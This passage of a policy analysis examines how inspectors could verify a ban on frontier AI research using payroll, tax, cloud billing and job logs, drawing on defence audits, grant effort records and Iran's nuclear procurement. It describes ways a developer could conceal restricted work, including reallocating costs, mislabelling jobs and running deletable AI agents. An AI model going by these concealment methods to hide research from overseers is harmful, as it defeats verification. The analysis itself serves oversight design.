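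This one check drew scrutiny because of complaints about DCAA's work, so it does not show how often floor checks go wrong in general. But unrecorded hours would be a serious problem at an AI developer. A few researchers could develop a new training method in the evenings while their timesheets stayed accurate about the working day and their payslips did not change.

Problems at the agency went well beyond floor checks. GAO's *DCAA Audits*, a 2009 report by Congress's auditors, says DCAA withdrew 80 problem audit reports. In one case, its staff spent 530 hours supporting an audit of a research grantee's billing system and reported that the controls were adequate, although the system did not exist.

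### Effort records for research grants

The US government uses a looser system for research grants to universities and other organisations. Professors often divide their time between several grants, teaching and administration. Under a federal regulation, 2 CFR 200.430, a university can charge part of a professor's salary to a grant only if its records accurately reflect the work she did. A budget drawn up beforehand is not enough on its own, but the university can use one provisionally and correct the charges later. Many universities ask researchers to confirm afterwards what percentage of their effort went to each activity.

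The records must cover all the work the university pays the person for, including work unrelated to the grant. A verification authority would benefit from adopting the same rule, because a declaration that listed only hours spent on permitted AI projects might account for 25 hours of a researcher's week and leave the rest blank.

The system is imprecise, and the regulation allows this. It states that teaching, research and administration overlap in universities and that salary costs often can't be divided exactly. Work overlaps at AI companies too. An engineer who makes a model cheaper to run for customers may discover something that also makes it cheaper to train. Percentages also don't show hours worked, since 20% could mean 8 hours a week or 14. The researcher and the university write the records, and both benefit if the grant pays more of the salary.

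Defence contracts and grants give funders leverage over record-keeping that an AI inspector would lack. According to the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert, a defence contractor must keep records adequate to support its costs, and the government can refuse to pay unsupported ones. Grant recipients also risk losing money if their records are poor. An AI developer funded by customers and investors would have little reason to keep good timesheets unless the law penalised it for bad ones.

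### How many people would inspectors have to follow?

These checks would be more practical if only a few people could do the restricted work. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based on a count of the contributors named in announcements and technical papers.

| Model | Contributors listed |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 559 |
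| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | 177 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

They raised the total to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which did not publish enough detail. The estimate is rough because each company decides whom to credit, and one model's contributor list may leave out people who worked on others. Payroll and tax records would give a better count.

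Scher and colleagues say that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is widely thought to be critical to frontier AI. Their evidence includes a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. If that is right, and humans are still doing the research, inspectors might only need to follow a few hundred people closely. They could interview each person several times a year and check every change of job.

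The number of people covered by Article IX's employment monitoring depends on where the authority draws the line. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues put the number with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. Scher's 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter. Tax offices could match records for that many people automatically, but inspectors could not interview them all regularly.

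It would also be hard to identify the few hundred critical people. High pay is a clue, since companies presumably pay most for the people they least want to lose, but it would also pick out executives and sales staff. The list would go out of date too, and a graduate student with a good idea could become important before earning a salary from any AI company.

The same records could help support people who lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. If a similar body paid former AI researchers, the verification authority would have payroll records that did not come from developers. It would know where those researchers were supposed to be working and could visit them, but it would not know what they did in their spare time.

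Scher expects that criminalizing the research would cut effort on it to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. For a field of 5,000 people, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 working full time. Payroll checks could give good evidence that most of the others had moved to different work. Those who carried on would be the most willing to take risks and the least likely to accept a traceable salary.

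### Privacy and abuse

Payroll files contain far more than an inspector needs. They can include home addresses, bank details, health insurance deductions and court-ordered payments to a former spouse. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China might each learn where the other's most valuable researchers live and how much they earn. An intelligence service could use that information to recruit or threaten them.

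Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement could leak sensitive information and create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the risk is smaller than on the current path. The draft requires reports on research verification to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Scher warns that verification methods could become tools for political repression or for suppressing legitimate research. Employment monitoring is an obvious candidate, because a government with a list of where every AI researcher works could easily use it to find its critics among them.

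Such a list also raises a question of fairness, because most of the people on it would have done nothing wrong but would face checks for years because they once had a legal job. Still, matching payroll against tax records is less intrusive than some of Scher's other proposals, such as monitoring software on work devices or secure offices where researchers can't bring their phones. An authority could start with employers' names and dates of employment, and ask for bank details only when something failed to match.

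### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing work towards superintelligence. But in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and the figure is Anthropic's own estimate, made by using its models to rate how much Claude was doing.

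Even if the true share is half as large, payroll has become a weaker guide to how much research a company does. Suppose that in January a developer pays 200 researchers a total of $10 million and spends $1 million running AI agents, programs that carry out research tasks with little supervision. In July it pays 100 researchers $5 million and spends $12 million on agents. Payroll, tax and badge records would all show that the research staff had halved, which would fit a declaration that the company was winding research down. But its monthly spending on research labour, human and automated, would have risen from $11 million to $17 million.

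An inspector would need to treat spending on AI models as a second payroll. If the developer rents another company's model, the supplier's bill is a counterparty record, and it typically gives the number of tokens the model processed and the account that used them. If the developer runs its own model on its own accelerators, there is no such bill, and the cost may be hidden within the cost of a shared computing pool, as it is at Anthropic.

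The second payroll would also lack most of the cross-checks described above. Agents have no wages reported to a tax office, no salaries paid through a bank, and no visas, badges or shares. A developer can start a thousand copies in the morning and delete them by the evening, so a monthly total is a poor guide to how many were working at any one time.

Inspectors can't interview an AI agent as they would an employee. They could question the model, but a fresh copy generally has no memory of what other copies did, and the developer controls its instructions. A restricted project with five people and a thousand agents would also have far fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 200 researchers.

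Agents are easier to monitor than people. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. A developer can also store all the text and code an agent works through, whereas nobody can record everything a researcher thinks about. Inspectors could adapt the floor check by arriving unannounced, choosing some of the agents then running, and reading their instructions and recent work. DCAA's advice on timing would matter even more for agents, because the developer could delete or rewrite the logs long before the end of the year.

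That visit would work only if the inspector knew the computers existed. Scher warns that AI systems, especially smaller models that can run on consumer hardware, are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. A person using such a model at home would have no payroll or supplier's invoice to check, and the extra electricity use might look like that of a new heater.

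## Can financial records tell permitted research from restricted research?

Financial records can rarely separate permitted from restricted research on their own, because a developer uses the same accelerators, staff and contracts for both. For example, FlashAttention, a method published in 2022, speeds up a language model by cutting the time that chips spend moving data to and from memory, and developers use it both to train models and to answer customers. Under the MIRI draft, an engineer might be free to look for such a method to make a chatbot faster, but not to make training cheaper. The salary, the chips and the cloud invoice would be the same in either case.

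A company chooses which costs its accounts list as "research and development" and which as "cost of revenue". When both kinds of work share a cluster, the amount under each label depends on how the company divides the cluster's costs.

### Dividing a shared bill

To allocate a shared cost, accountants add up its components, choose a measure of use, such as accelerator-hours, and charge each activity for its share. They also have to decide who pays for unused hours.

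Suppose a developer rents 100,000 accelerators at $2.50 an hour each. Over a 30-day month, that is 72 million accelerator-hours and costs $180 million. Answering customers takes 24 million of those hours, research takes 36 million, and the chips are idle for 12 million. Of the research hours, 20 million fall at night, on chips the developer keeps for daytime customers.

| Allocation rule | Customer service | Research |
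|---|---|---|
| Split the bill in proportion to hours used | $72m | $108m |
| Charge customer service for the idle hours as well | $90m | $90m |
| Do the same, but charge night-time research only $0.50 an hour for running costs | $130m | $50m |

An accountant could defend any of these rules, for example by arguing that idle chips are waiting for customers, or that research at night costs little extra if the developer would have rented the chips anyway. By switching from the first rule to the last, the developer would more than halve its reported research spending without cancelling any experiments.

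Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared pool of computing, Tom's Hardware reports. Relabeling 10% of its $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 would move $895 million between categories, enough to rent about 75,000 H100s for those six months at the October price of $2.74 an hour.

Comparing the cost of serving customers with the revenue they bring in is one way to catch a change of accounting rule, since customers can confirm what they paid. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. If it had moved another $3 billion of research computing into serving costs, the figure would have been 33 cents. However, the actual figure was 88 cents a year earlier, and fourteenfold revenue growth can explain the fall without any hidden research. Short-term conditions also affect such ratios. According to the investment-research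 company Sacra, Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, and Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to expensive short-term computing.

A company's motives can affect how it classifies computing costs. A company selling shares would want its serving costs to look low, so that each sale looks profitable, and would gain by counting doubtful costs as research. A developer hiding research after a ban would want to count research as serving costs. If the share of computing labelled "customer service" jumped in the month the ban began, an inspector should ask for the allocation rules from before and after, and recalculate the shares for that month and the previous one under the old rule.

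Companies also spread costs across years, which accountants call amortisation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found an example in press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The documents listed OpenAI's computing costs for the year as $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running its models and $1 billion for research, with the research cost amortised over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research computing in 2024. On that assumption, if OpenAI had stopped all research that December, its 2025 accounts would still have shown $1 billion of research expense. An inspector should therefore start from the cloud company's invoices, which show when the computing was done.

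### What a declared cost leaves out

A declaration can be accurate and still leave out most of the research, depending on which costs it covers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, a language model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The figure assumes a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, chips with the computing power of an H100 but slower connections between them. According to the report, the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes.

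The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the size of the model and its training data that the run needed about 2.5 million hours. It puts the cost at only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes cheaper computing.

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. OODA Loop, summarising an analysis of the same fleet of about 50,000 chips, gives $1.3 billion for the servers. These estimates are uncertain, and comparing them directly with the $5.576 million for the official V3 run is misleading, because a company uses its servers for years and for many jobs. Comparing chip-hours is fairer. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and the official V3 run would have taken 1.6% of the hours those 20,000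 chips could provide in a year.

DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and SemiAnalysis lists the chips' uses as trading, inference (running finished models), training and research. An inspector looking at DeepSeek's hardware purchases would have to separate the fund's trading from AI work before trying to tell permitted research from restricted research.

Readers easily lose track of what a published cost covers. In a table of models, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives $5.576 million for V3 and $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1. The second figure covers only one three-week stage of M1's training, as a note in the table explains, and excludes the computing used for the model M1 started from. A reader who skipped the note might think M1 cost a tenth as much as V3. A verification authority would have the same problem with developers' declarations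 if it let each developer decide what "training cost" means.

OpenAI's spending shows how much a narrow definition can miss. Epoch estimated what OpenAI paid for the final training runs of the models it released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low values together give about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. It put the final runs at roughly $500 million in total, or 10% of the $5 billion it attributed to research and development computing.

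The total is uncertain because OpenAI's documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, and nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes training from research. Epoch later wrote that the meaning of the $1 billion research item was unclear. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact total. The final runs would be about 12% of the total with $1 billion of research computing instead of $2 billion, and about 8% with $3 billion.

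Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since had to disclose their spending on research computing, after listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those figures with estimates for the models each company published. They matched each period of spending to models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for the computing before the release.

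| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, Denain and Wu put the share at about 12%. They also warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

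The rest of the money went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Restricted research would mostly fall in this remainder, but so would much permitted work. A developer could not explain this spending by saying that it only reproduces published methods, because Epoch AI finds that companies following the leaders still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. It could not cite the spending alone as proof of innovation either.

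The share of computing that goes to neither training runs nor outside customers may grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for rapid AI progress, projects that a leading developer will come to use 35% of its computing for research experiments and 20% for generating training data, while training runs and outside customers take smaller shares than they do now.

Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data, but Anthropic's prospectus has since provided only some. An authority would have to ask for the full list of uses and define each one, so that a failed run or an abandoned experiment is listed separately.

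### How little an idea can cost

Even a complete list of uses would not make restricted research stand out by its cost. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how much computing researchers needed to develop the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 of their innovations in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

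About half of the innovations would still have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The same was true with no more total operations than were used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Scher estimates that this training took around 10^21 FLOP.

At 40% utilisation, an H100 needs about 700 hours to perform 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $1,750 at an illustrative $2.50 an hour. Eight H100s could finish the work in less than four days. Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for pre-training, between 15% and 35%, which would raise the cost to between $2,000 and $4,700. The transformer, the design on which most current language models are based, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop by Barnett's count. At 40% utilisation and $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $70.

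Anthropic spent about $1,240 a second on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so nobody could find a $1,750 experiment in its accounts by looking for unexplained money. A small group also wouldn't need a large developer's cluster. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight.

Some innovations need plenty of hardware but few operations. Nine of the 36 used negligible FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, and the researchers only had to check that they worked. One of these, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s combined. Renting 50 H100s for a day costs $3,000 at the same price, so this kind of experiment would also barely show up in a cloud bill, though the number of chips might reveal it.

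Barnett's figures are a lower bound on what the researchers used, because published papers leave out failed attempts. If researchers abandoned nine ideas for every one they published, the cost would rise to about $17,500. He also looked only at open models and pre-training, and the leading companies may need more computing for the methods they keep secret. But researchers who faced a cap would probably use their computing more carefully.

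The main reply is that a small experiment does not establish that a method works in a large model. Barnett counted only the paper that introduced each innovation, and few of those papers tested it at a large scale. Scher cites remarks by Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones. He also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on how much computing the model uses. A group trying to push the frontier would therefore need more chips and spend more money, which would make it easier to detect.

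The computing used to develop new ideas is also rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the FLOP in the original experiments grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A project of that size would occupy 1,000 H100s for a month and cost about $1.7 million. That would be a strikingly large purchase for a university group or a start-up, but it is about 0.05% of what Anthropic spent in an average month last quarter.

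*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that researchers may need less computing, because better methods would continue to improve language models even if the supply of computing stopped growing. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B using 2.788 million H800-hours, while Llama used 30.84 million hours on better chips. This shows that new methods can greatly reduce the computing needed for a final run. It doesn't show that finding those methods took little computing, because DeepSeek left its earlier experiments out of the total.

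The reply applies best to isolated researchers, who would struggle to pay for large tests. It is weaker for a large developer, which could do the small experiments without visibly changing its spending and then run the large test as part of a permitted project. Even a test just below the size at which the MIRI draft requires approval would cost less than $20,000.

### How tax offices judge research claims

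Tax offices have experience judging what research spending was for, because many governments reduce the taxes of companies that do research. In the United States, a company can claim a credit if its work used experiments to try to resolve a technical uncertainty, with the aim of making a new or improved product or process. Britain has a similar test, which requires the project to seek an advance in science or technology. Routine work by scientists does not qualify.

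Companies claim the American research tax credit on Form 6765. The Internal Revenue Service has added a section to the form where they divide their spending among "business components", the products, processes or software they were trying to improve. For each component, they list wages, supplies, rented computers and payments to outside researchers separately, and they split the wages among people who did, supervised or supported the research. A verification authority could copy this format almost unchanged. The records would show, for example, that a project called "faster customer replies" had 40 researchers and $30 million of computing, and an inspector could ask why it needed so much.

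HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, has also opened enquiries into randomly chosen claims for research tax relief. A random sample lets it estimate how often companies get claims wrong across the whole scheme, whereas it would learn little about the rest by investigating only suspicious claims. An authority could check project labels the same way, by having specialists read the work of some randomly chosen projects every quarter. It could then use the share with false labels to judge how far to trust the others.

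Neither country's test distinguishes restricted research from permitted research, because tax officials ask only whether the work was research. A new training method and a new system for medical diagnosis could both qualify, but the MIRI draft would restrict only the first.

Tax relief also gives a company a reason to describe ordinary work as research, whereas a ban would give a developer a reason to describe research as ordinary work. A tax claim could therefore be a useful cross-check. If a developer told the tax office that it had spent $50 million developing more efficient training methods, and told inspectors that it had stopped such work, one of the two statements would be false. The tax claim is not a counterparty record, because the developer wrote it, but the developer would be reluctant to give up the relief. A careful developer would leave the restricted project out of its claim,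 but the tax office could then see the claim fall while the developer's wages and cloud bills did not.

### Project codes and job-level billing

If every timesheet, purchase and computing job carried the code of a declared project, inspectors would have a record of the work's stated purpose, made at the time. Cloud companies already let customers label the machines they rent and divide the bill by label. Customers write these labels themselves, so they can easily write false ones. But if somebody else receives a copy of the code when a job starts, the developer can't choose a different explanation later.

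Job-level billing goes further by recording which accelerators each job used, for how long and under which code. The hours for all jobs, plus idle hours, should add up to the cloud company's total. Inspectors would have the measured hours before any accountant divided the cost, so changing the allocation rule could no longer hide anything. They could also compare staff with computing. A project with 30 researchers and almost no accelerator-hours, or the reverse, would justify a visit.

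The pattern of jobs can reveal more than their cost. Suppose a developer's log contains 60 jobs under the code for customer support. Each trained a small model from scratch on 64 accelerators for two hours, and they differed in only one setting. Together they used 7,680 accelerator-hours and cost $19,200, about 0.01% of the $180 million monthly bill in the earlier example. They look like ablation experiments, and customer support does not normally involve training 60 new models. An inspector who selected jobs by cost, as auditors often do with payments, would almost certainly miss them, but software that searched the log for repeated runs would find them quickly.

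Permitted research also involves ablation experiments, so the inspector would still have to read the source code for those jobs. A list of project codes could help by limiting what each project may do. Scher's catalogue includes registering plans for controlled research in advance, and an authority could issue a project code only after reviewing the plan. Inspectors would then compare each job with a plan the developer had already committed to, such as a new model for reading X-rays, instead of asking what the job might have been for.

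A cloud company's copy of the job log would be better evidence than the developer's only if the company ran the job scheduler or received each entry as it was made. A developer with its own data centres has no such supplier, so it would have to send the log directly to the verification authority, under a rule that prevented later changes.

Even a genuine log can mislead if one computing job serves two purposes. A developer could add an experimental training method to a permitted run for a medical model, and the project code, plan and hours would all still match. The restricted work would add nothing to the bill, and only someone who read the training code would see it.

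## What has tracing purchases revealed about hidden weapons programmes and diverted AI chips?

Export-control investigators have long had to judge why a buyer wants equipment that has innocent uses. Hospitals, factories and universities regularly order vacuum pumps, magnets and high-speed cameras, which nuclear weapons programmes also need. Investigators can rarely tell the buyer's purpose from the item alone, so they collect different records of the same purchase and look for details that conflict.

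### Tracing a dual-use purchase

Investigators usually begin with the specification, the technical description of what the buyer ordered. A food company, for example, has little use for valves that can withstand uranium gas. They then look at the stated end user, the organisation that is supposed to use the goods. Exporters often ask the end user for a signed promise that the use will be peaceful. Next they look at the consignee, whoever receives the shipment, which may be the end user, a trading company or a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others. Finally, they look at who paid and what route the goods took.

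Any of these can look odd for ordinary reasons. Universities buy through central purchasing offices, parent companies pay their subsidiaries' bills, and a lot of world trade changes ships in Singapore. Investigators become more suspicious when several details conflict, for example when a university orders the equipment, an unrelated company pays, and the crates go to a warehouse in a third country. A three-way match would miss this because the quantity and price could still agree.

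The conflict is hard to see because no single party has every record. The seller has the order and the end user's promise, the bank knows who paid, and the shipping company knows the delivery address. Each may have good reason to think the sale is normal.

### Iran's Physics Research Center

Iran set up the Physics Research Center (PHRC) in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian, a site in north Tehran. It told the IAEA that the centre prepared for nuclear attacks and accidents and advised the Ministry of Defence, and that this work stopped in 1998. Other governments told the agency that PHRC managed an undeclared nuclear programme. Both accounts appear in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011).

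Much of the public evidence about PHRC's buying comes from about 1,600 telexes from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Telexes were typed messages that companies sent over a dedicated network before email. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group headed by David Albright, analysed them in a series of reports in 2012. Western intelligence agencies began intercepting telexes from an Iranian university in the early 1990s, according to Truthout's *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme*.

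One of the best-documented purchases is of two whole-body counters, which measure radioactive material inside a person. Albright and Brannan (2012), in *The Telexes*, trace the order from its first enquiry in late 1990, which Sharif University of Technology in Tehran sent to the Vienna agent of Canberra Industries, an American manufacturer. The same buyer also wanted a multichannel analyser, which sorts radiation signals by energy.

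Canberra twice asked the US Commerce Department whether it needed an individual licence for the counters, and the department said no in August 1991 and again in January 1992. That same January, the department refused to let Canberra export the analyser, calling the university an "inappropriate recipient of controlled U.S. origin commodities." Officials distrusted the university enough to block the analyser, but they let the two counters through because the rules for those were looser.

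The next table sets what Canberra and the licensing officials could see against the details that later pointed to PHRC.

| Part of the purchase | What the supplier or officials saw | What pointed to PHRC |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Equipment for radiation safety | Nothing, since a hospital or laboratory could use it |
| End user and consignee | Health Physics Department of Sharif University | Message numbers in the form that PHRC used |
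| Contact details | The university's telex number at first | PHRC's telex number by April 1992, on messages still addressed to the university |
| Person in charge | Dr Shahmoradi, apparently of the university | He was also the head of PHRC |
| Place of installation | An unmarked garage near Karaj, 45 minutes from Tehran | One counter later turned up at PHRC's own site |

PHRC gave its outgoing messages reference numbers that followed a pattern, which nobody thought to disguise. The two enquiries to Vienna fitted the pattern even though they came from the university's machine, and Albright and Brannan infer that PHRC's Department 6, which dealt with radiation safety, had written them. A supplier with one or two messages could not have spotted the pattern, which emerged only from a large collection sent to many companies and showed that different orders had the same author.

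In October 1991 the courier company could not deliver two packages to Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi-Zavareh, the head of PHRC, at the university. An earlier message suggests that they contained American export documents for him to sign. Someone in Vienna asked for a second attempt, this time for the attention of the purchasing manager or "Mr. Dr. Ali Akbar Saeehi". Albright and Brannan take this to be Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran the university at the time and was Iran's foreign minister when they published.

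Canberra's technicians installed the counters in 1993 or 1994 inside two ordinary-looking truck trailers, which were parked in a garage among storage buildings and a few tractors. After the technicians left, Iran could tow the trailers anywhere. An installer can confirm only where a machine was on the day they saw it working, and an accelerator server is easier to move than a trailer.

The paperwork did not expose the purchase. In 2003 the IAEA learned of a whole-body counter in a trailer at Lavisan-Shian, which seemed odd for a military site with no declared nuclear work. Iran demolished the buildings there in late 2003 and early 2004, saying that it was returning the land to the city. It let inspectors see the two counters in June 2004, about ten years after they were installed and more than thirteen years after they were ordered. But the demolition could not destroy the American licensing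 file or the messages sent abroad, so investigators could still reconstruct the sale.

### Who paid

A front can place an order in its own name more easily than it can pay for it, because the seller wants to deal with whoever has the money. In the telexes described in Albright and Brannan's *The Physics Research Center Telexes*, the university's purchasing department placed the first order, and PHRC or Shahmoradi appeared when it was time to pay.

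In one case, Salehi signed a letter in 1991 assuring a European supplier that its goods had no military use and were for teaching, demonstrations or student research. The supplier then had trouble getting paid by the Frankfurt branch of Bank Sepah, an Iranian bank. The branch sent its questions to Shahmoradi at PHRC's telex number rather than to the university, presumably because he was the customer who could answer them.

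In another telex, sent in June 1996, Bank Sepah in Tehran told its Frankfurt branch to open a letter of credit for 334,500 Deutsche Marks "by order of" PHRC, to buy a gamma camera from a German supplier of medical equipment. A gamma camera makes images from the radiation a patient's body gives off. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller presents the right documents, so this telex recorded the buyer, the seller, the price and the goods together. The telexes contain nothing else about the camera, and it is not known whether it ever arrived.

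Albright and Brannan conclude that, besides Sharif University, PHRC probably used a second university, Amir Kabir, to order an American minicomputer, and that it used the name of Kala Naft, a company that bought equipment for Iran's oil and gas industry. Britain and Japan sanctioned Kala Naft about ten years later. Shahmoradi had earlier worked for an Iranian missile organisation, and some of the trading companies that served him there later served PHRC. Investigators who had already identified one of those companies could have used it to find the next programme.

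Some attempts were clumsy. A message to the supplier in the Salehi case stated or implied that the requested parts were "components for nuclear research and uranium enrichment". The supplier declined to quote a price for fear of breaking export law.

Once a front becomes known, buying under its name gets harder. In December 1993 the journalist Mark Hibbs quoted a senior German official as saying that Germany would "categorically" block any transfer destined for Sharif University, as Arms Control Wonk (2014) recounts. Albright and Brannan report that PHRC had used the university less after press reports that year linked it to a secret enrichment programme. Publicity therefore helped German exporters avoid one customer, but it also gave PHRC a reason to buy under other names.

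### What Iran replied

Iran told the IAEA that the whole-body counters were for its civilian Atomic Energy Organization, which had installed them at a nuclear research centre for medicine and agriculture in Karaj. Albright and Brannan are sceptical because the technicians saw no sign of a nuclear centre and no work that would need such equipment. They accept that the garage may have belonged to the centre, but think Iran chose it to hide where the counters were going next, which would also explain the trailers.

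For purchases that seemed to involve PHRC, Iran's answer was that the centre's head had been helping his colleagues at the university. Truthout lists the evidence Iran produced in 2007 and 2008:

| Purchase | Why it looked suspicious | Iran's explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-vacuum equipment | Useful for uranium enrichment | Student experiments with thin coatings | Instruction manuals, internal letters, shipping documents |
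| Ring magnets | Parts for enrichment centrifuges | Student experiments on electromagnetism | Manuals, funding requests, supplier's invoice |
| Balancing machine | Can balance centrifuge rotors | Mechanical engineering department | Similar documents, and inspectors found the machine there |
| 45 cylinders of fluorine | Needed to make uranium gas | Research on the stability of plastic containers | Request letter and correspondence with the university's president |

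The balancing machine best supports Iran's account, because inspectors saw it where Iran said it was. For the fluorine, there were only documents written by the buyer's own side. The evidence for the magnets is somewhere in between, since a supplier's invoice can show that a sale took place but not which department wanted them.

Truthout concludes that analysts made a fundamental error when they saw a dual-use item and a military telex number and assumed that the military was buying. It also criticises Albright for writing about the telexes without mentioning Iran's documents. The criticism is fair for these four purchases, but Truthout does not discuss the whole-body counters, one of which inspectors traced to the military site.

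It also overstates how far the IAEA accepted Iran's case. The phrase it quotes, "no longer outstanding", comes from the agency's 2008 findings on uranium contamination. By February 2008 the IAEA had settled the six questions on a list agreed with Iran, but it still wanted an explanation of purchases and research by military institutes. Salehi's role is also disputed. Israel Hayom reported that a spokesman for Iran's mission to the United Nations denied that Salehi had taken part in illicit activity.

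### How much the purchases established

For its 2011 report on Iran, the IAEA received material from more than ten governments, including procurement information, financial records, health and safety documents and travel details of people allegedly involved. Agency staff also interviewed a member of the network that had supplied Iran. The agency judged the information credible overall because independent sources agreed on technical content, names and dates.

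The agency's list of purchases included fast electronic switches that can fire detonators, high-speed cameras, neutron sources and radiation detectors. It also included training courses on subjects such as the behaviour of shock waves, which leave an invoice but involve no shipment of goods. The agency acknowledged that the items had civilian uses, but it was worried by the combination and by the buyers' links to one programme, which it called the AMAD Plan.

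Iran also had an innocent motive for hiding behind other companies. International sanctions made it hard for its Atomic Energy Organization to buy equipment even for declared work, as the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) notes. One company, Kimia Maadan, allegedly did chemical engineering for the AMAD Plan and helped the civilian organisation with its buying. Even if investigators had identified Kimia Maadan as a front, they would have had to work out which customer each order was for.

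An AI developer under a research ban could have similar reasons to keep its purchases quiet. Companies hide orders from competitors, and a chip buyer in a sanctioned country might use a middleman to get hardware for permitted work.

In 2015 Iran confirmed to the agency that it had once asked about buying a particular high-speed camera, but said the camera was for a conventional purpose and that it never bought it. Iran also repeated its denial that a named company had tried to acquire high-speed switches. The agency had received no new information about procurement since 2011 and had none about any relevant attempt after 2007, so it could not investigate either point further.

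The IAEA's final assessment was more cautious than the Institute's. Albright and Brannan wrote that PHRC ran a secret military nuclear programme whose long-term aim was to prepare for weapons. The IAEA concluded that, before the end of 2003, Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. It found no sign of undeclared production of nuclear material beyond what Iran later admitted. According to the excerpt in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the work did not go further than feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills and technology.

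Purchases gave inspectors names, dates and equipment to ask about, while the material accounts were too imprecise to settle whether Iran's AMAD Plan had uranium metal. Governments had told the agency that the plan had kilograms of it available. In August 2011 inspectors at a Tehran laboratory measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium metal and waste than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared. Three years later the agency re-examined the figures and attributed the gap to measurement uncertainty. In 2015 it assessed that any quantity of the kind governments had described would also have been within the uncertainty of the accounts.

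### Collecting enquiries from suppliers

The IAEA began to collect this kind of evidence systematically after intelligence work outside the agency exposed Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan had supplied the programme. The agency already had experience of Iraq's undeclared programme and had noticed weak signs in Libya, but had not known whether they mattered. In November 2004 it set up a unit to analyse covert nuclear trade. The unit's head, Tarvainen, described its work in *Unfair Trade* (2009).

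Under the unit's outreach programme, which started in 2006, governments pass on enquiries that their companies have received and exports that they have refused. The agency had approached some 20 states by the end of 2007. The idea is that a secret programme has to buy sensitive items on the open market and leaves traces when it tries. If a company turns down an odd order, no sale appears in its ledger or bank statements. The only evidence is the email asking for a price, which is sent before any payment would be made.

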